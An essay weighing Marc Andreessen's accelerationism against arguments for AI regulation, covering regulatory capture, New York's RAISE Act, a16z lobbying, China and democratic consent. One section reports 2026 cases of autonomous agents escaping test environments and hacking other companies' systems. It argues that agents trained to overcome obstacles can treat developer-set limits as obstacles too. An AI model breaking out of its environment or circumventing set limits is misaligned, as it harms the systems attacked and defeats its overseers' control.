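These calculations are needed only if the feared harms are real. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about technologies such as electric lighting, cars and radio. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Public-health experts did so in the 1920s, when they warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Companies sold it anyway, and it poisoned people for decades. A long record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next warning, but somebody still has to check whether it is right.

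Andreessen adds that every proposed bad use of AI he knows of is already illegal. This may be nearly true, but criminal law works best on people the police can reach. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) mentions a September report by Anthropic about criminals and foreign state-sponsored groups that had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. American prosecutors can do little about a foreign state, and convicting someone after an epidemic does not undo the deaths.

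Criminal law also requires a culprit, and it is unclear who that would be if an AI agent broke into a computer system that nobody told it to attack.

### Whether AI has goals

Barrett recounts that in July 2026 swarms of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems. Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

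Three years earlier Andreessen had called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that AI is code under human control and has not been through the evolution that gave animals their drive to survive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejected this argument in a 2023 reply.

The argument fails because something can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program doesn't want anything in the way a person does, but it will take an undefended queen, and if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it will find another. Developers train agents to finish tasks despite obstacles, and an agent can treat a limit its developer set as another obstacle to get around.

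The 2026 incidents are evidence against the claim that people control AI systems, at least on those occasions, though they are not evidence that the systems hate people or want to survive. They also weaken another of Andreessen's complaints, that those who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say when the danger begins, because developers can observe an agent leaving its test environment and count how often it happens. An accelerationist might answer that engineers learn from such failures and fix them, which is a good answer as long as the failures stay small.

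### Choosing what to speed up

Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He set out this view, which he calls d/acc, in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The technologies he favours include vaccines and clean indoor air to protect against pandemics, secure software to protect against hackers, and tools that help people judge information without a central censor.

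In a follow-up in January 2025, little more than a year after proposing what to accelerate, Buterin added measures in case defence falls behind. He favoured legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large-scale AI hardware would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running.

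Andreessen also wants AI for defence, but he would speed up everything else too, so attackers would also get better tools. Buterin's difficulty is deciding what counts as defensive, since a program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender. Verdon would add that no official knows enough to choose which direction technology should take, which is the knowledge problem again.

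The history of solar power is a good reply to Verdon. Governments supported it generously when panels were too expensive to compete. Manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and market demand then drove most of the growth. By 2023 the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of the world's nuclear plants. Officials didn't have to know which manufacturers would succeed. Andreessen's manifesto calls nuclear fission the "silver bullet" for clean energy and does not mention solar power. Governments have also backed energy technologies that disappointed, so solar shows only that public steering can work.

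### China

Andreessen fears Chinese dominance in AI because, he writes, China's government sees the technology as a way to control people. Barrett replies that competition with China "makes no sense upon close scrutiny" as an argument against regulation. The evidence from 2026 supports Andreessen more than Barrett's reply suggests.

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is small. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers unreleased models. But if American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would probably lose their lead.

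The same figures count against Andreessen's remedy. American companies have raced since he wrote his essay, and they are only a few months ahead. One reason the lead is so small may be distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that a US official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too.

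Andreessen's support for unrestricted open source is hard to reconcile with his aim of beating China, since Chinese companies can download whatever American companies release. Winning the race also would not protect against an AI system that its developers could not control. His argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a few weeks of extra testing, which would be shorter than the current American lead. It does not apply to a slowdown that both countries agree to and can verify, though nobody has yet shown that they could manage one.

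## Whether regulation protects the public or the incumbents

Complying with a rule costs money, and a large company can spread that cost over more sales than a small one. Andreessen thinks large AI companies know this and use regulation to get rid of rivals. His argument has four steps:

1. Sincere people call for rules on AI because they fear it.
2. Large AI companies support the rules, because compliance costs keep startups out.
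3. The companies have the money and the lobbyists to shape the details, so they get what they want and the sincere people don't.
4. So rules on AI development will protect incumbents instead of the public.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The idea comes from the American economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle noticed that industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he might get rid of them. He illustrated this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support because they object to drinking and bootleggers support because they sell more when legal sellers are shut.

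Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s. He casts people who fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, who would form "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He made the same charge against "big companies" on a podcast, but an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples, according to Fortune (2023).

Andreessen also changes the ending of Yandle's story. He writes that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong, whereas Yandle wrote that both groups gain. The Baptists do get the bars closed on Sundays. A company can therefore profit from a law that also protects the public, so its support for the law does not show that the law is bad.

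Some details of a law suggest that bootleggers helped shape it. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), lists stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for firms already in the market, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. His favourite example is a 1977 American law that delighted producers of dirty coal by requiring every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. He thought industries would find it harder to exploit the common law, under which judges hear claims for damage case by case, because judges are somewhat unpredictable and nobody can build a national cartel around their decisions.

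Campaigns against regulation can also have bootleggers, people who back a cause because they profit from it. An investor who wants fewer rules only to earn more can repeat the arguments of an accelerationist who sincerely believes that AI will cure diseases.

### What happened to the banks

Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but that the big banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger".

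The timing does not fit this account very well. The five largest commercial banks held less than 10% of the industry's assets in 1990, about 15% in 1994, when Congress removed most limits on interstate banking, and 44% in 2014, according to Brookings (2017). Using a different dataset, Fohlin and Jaremski (2023) put their share at 45.2% in 2019. The banks were already giants when Congress passed Dodd-Frank, having grown through decades of mergers and deregulation and through the government's actions during the crisis. Since then they have grown in dollars, but so has the whole industry. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the big banks and so has an interest in the answer, says its members' share of banking assets has fallen since 2008.

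Market shares alone can't show what would have happened without the law. The economists Dean Corbae and Pablo D'Erasmo tried to find out with a model of the banking industry, which the Philadelphia Fed summarises. In the model, they raised banks' required capital from 4% to 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, roughly as the reforms did. Fewer new banks entered and the industry became more concentrated, as Andreessen would expect, but fewer banks failed. Total lending fell by 9% in the long run, though the economy as a whole was slightly better off.

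Economists disagree about Dodd-Frank's effect on small banks. Lux and Greene (2015), in *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, found that community banks lost market share almost twice as fast after the law as in the four years before it. In testimony to Congress, Gordon (2015) replied that over a longer period the rate of decline barely changed. On balance, Dodd-Frank is a fair example of a law that made entry harder, but it also gave the public something in return.

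### New York's thresholds

Legislators can try to avoid capture by exempting small companies from some or all requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and must also write and publish safety protocols, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, such as publishing a transparency report by the time they release a model. Companies that only build on other developers' models have none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

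Judged by the signs Yandle describes, this does not look like a law designed for bootleggers, his term for those who profit from a regulation. It is stricter with established companies than with newcomers, and it lets developers write their own protocols instead of prescribing a technology.

It also follows advice from a16z. Writing for the firm in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued that legislators should define large developers by revenue rather than by computing power or training costs. Computers get faster, so a computing threshold that covers only the largest developers today may cover everybody later. Training costs are hard to assign because developers build on one another's work. They estimate that the final training run for one of DeepSeek's small models probably cost less than $1,000, but that the research behind it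 and the models it drew on cost closer to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with plenty of it can afford lawyers. New York's original bill defined large developers by computing power, but a 2026 amendment switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

Appenzeller and Perault had much higher thresholds in mind, though. They mention a proposed Texas threshold of $100 billion, 200 times New York's. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned far less than that, so the Texas threshold would have exempted two of the leading developers.

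Above the $500 million revenue threshold, regulation could still favor the largest developers. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for one just over the threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $100 billion. Thresholds can also discourage startups from growing, as Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, agreed in a Lawfare conversation. Dodd-Frank, which adds requirements at $10 billion in assets, gave some banks a reason to buy others and spread the fixed cost, according to research described by CTMfile. But few companies would turn down hundreds of millions in sales to save $5 million. The amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue at the threshold and unlikely to ruin a startup or deter a large company.

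### Why a16z opposes state laws anyway

In June 2025 a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including a16z, campaigned against the RAISE Act, saying it went "far beyond targeted oversight" (City & State New York's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025)). Perault gave fuller reasons in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. When the host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that a law covering only five to 15 companies was a reasonable compromise, Perault answered that this was "the thing we fear most". He wants a founder with five engineers to be able to build the most advanced models, and he thinks such a law accepts a concentrated market and helps create one.

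The law is not that founder's main obstacle. Even a16z lists computing power and skilled staff among the things startups struggle to obtain, and no state legislature can make those cheap. The heavier duties also wouldn't apply until the founder earned $500 million. Perault's worry makes more sense as a prediction about politics, since officials used to dealing with a handful of companies may write later rules with only those companies in mind.

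He also doubts that published safety protocols prevent many accidents, and Labenz largely agreed, saying their main value is to let the public know what developers are doing. This is a reasonable criticism of a weak law, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same law is a crushing burden. Perault argues that forcing companies to speculate about long-term dangers probably violates the First Amendment. He would have them publish simple facts instead, such as the date at which a model's training data ends. That date would help people judge whether the model knows about recent events, but not whether it can help build a weapon.

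The firm's broader complaint is the number of laws. Perault (2025) argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that large companies can assign lawyers and engineers to 50 sets of rules, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) report in *The Evidence Gap* that by March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year. Most bills never become law, and New York changed its act partly to match California's, but a small company still has to find out which rules apply to it.

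The firm would let states punish harmful uses of AI and leave the regulation of model design to Congress. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, add that if Congress does nothing, states still may not fill the gap with sweeping laws. On that view, no legislature in the country decides how companies develop AI as long as Congress is deadlocked.

### Little Tech goes into politics

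In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the capture argument into a political programme. They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and that they would support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. Later that month they explained why they were backing Donald Trump for president. Trump's platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Horowitz said that government should regulate problems when they appear instead of trying to anticipate them.

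The coalition that fought the RAISE Act also backed Senator Ted Cruz's proposed pause on state AI regulation (American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*). The Senate rejected the pause 99 to 1 in July 2025. The White House then issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

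The sums involved have grown quickly. In the summer of 2025 the coalition spent about $120,000 on Google and Facebook advertisements against the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, describes Leading the Future as a $100 million super PAC that a16z helped to launch. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Johnston writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns against a16z's position, but TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* also describes the firm as a backer.

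Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. The super PAC's leaders said laws like this one would slow American progress and help China win the AI race, which is a different argument from the one about startups. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another of the super PAC's founding donors. If incumbents wanted regulation to keep startups out, Brockman should have been on the other side.

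### The government withdraws two models

In June 2026 the Trump administration, which a16z's founders had supported, began restricting the release of AI models, as they had feared its predecessor would. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis published by Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

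Masnick (2026) wrote on June 29, in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, that Andreessen and Horowitz had said nothing about this, and concluded that they had never cared much about policy. As evidence, he cites their 2024 podcast, in which they complained that Biden would not meet them and described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Ezra Klein took a related view in a 2023 column, reading Andreessen's manifesto as mainly a complaint that society has gone soft.

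The founders' silence is weak evidence of their motive, and they could say that Anthropic is not a startup in need of their help. But Andreessen's 2023 plan ruled out requiring any developer, large or small, to get permission before a release. Their firm had also promised to oppose politicians who harm startups, which might have given it a reason to object, since the power used against Anthropic in June could later be used against a startup.

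The episode doesn't fit the usual account of regulatory capture, because the government acted against two of the largest developers. It does support Andreessen's distrust of officials with broad discretion. No legislature had voted on these restrictions. A company facing rules like these depends on access to the people in charge, and most startups have no chance of a three-hour dinner with the president.

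### Builders who want to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the ability to slow AI down deliberately would give safety research time to catch up. In a second part, published in November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also entered electoral politics, giving $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

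Andreessen would see a leading company that persuades everyone to slow down as a bootlegger, because it keeps its lead. Yandle gives a similar example from the timber industry. When the government closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the spotted owl, lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with plenty of its own land, reported an 81% rise in quarterly earnings.

According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers made much the same accusation in a lawsuit filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety.

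Supporters of regulation can answer that a delay Anthropic imposes on itself, while rivals carry on, costs it money and doesn't shield it from competition. They can also argue from the lawsuit that if companies may not agree among themselves to be careful, somebody else has to set the pace, and a legislature can do it without forming a cartel. The capture argument would still apply to the details of the rules. A rule that froze every developer at its current level would suit the leaders very well, while one that made all developers pass the same safety test would protect the leaders much less.

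### Who agreed to this

The capture argument is about how regulation goes wrong, but critics of the builders also object to the alternative, in which the people who gain most from AI make decisions for everybody else. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes of the attempt to build machines that can replace human workers: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Lovely is criticising Amodei, who favours regulation, so his objection applies to cautious builders as well as accelerationists. He argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build such systems at all, whereas companies ask the public only how they should behave.

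Amodei replies that legitimate democratic processes should control AI. He has told CBS that a group of elected governments might share some kind of oversight, though setting it up would take years. Lovely finds this inadequate because Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

Gurri (2025) adds in *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor* that the public paid for much of what made the builders rich. Government researchers developed the internet's basic protocols, and Andreessen's Mosaic browser came from a public university that received a large federal grant. This history undermines any claim that builders owe nothing to the state, though it does not by itself give the public a veto over everything people later build on that research.

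Accelerationists have two good replies. The first is that nobody voted on the car or the internet either, and people who would benefit from faster AI have not consented to a delay. Lovely would say that no earlier product threatened to replace human labour in general. The second is that handing decisions to agencies may only replace one unaccountable group with another. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, concedes much of this, writing that independent agencies already suffered from industry capture and slow procedures before the Supreme Court let the president fire most of their heads at will. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs.

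Kornbluh's solution is to give officials less discretion. Congress would write specific duties and deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, and developers would be liable for foreseeable injuries. Yandle would probably like the liability best, since it resembles the common law. He was suspicious of citizen lawsuits because environmental groups that sued over technical violations sometimes helped enforce an industry's cartel.

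Voters can replace the politicians who write the rules or appoint the regulators, but not the heads of AI companies. Kornbluh says voters made clear in the November 2026 elections that they want government to step in. One winner, Adam Hamilton of Kansas, has proposed an AI agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but a single Senate race is weak evidence of what voters want for AI.

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, is evidence against the claim that the public shares the accelerationists' impatience. But people answering a poll usually have no time to study the subject or hear the other side, and they don't have to give anything up. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may change their mind on learning that a slowdown would delay a cancer drug, or may become more certain after reading about agents that broke out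 of their test environments. The answer also doesn't show whether people want a liability law, a licence or a complete ban, so legislators would still have to choose among them.
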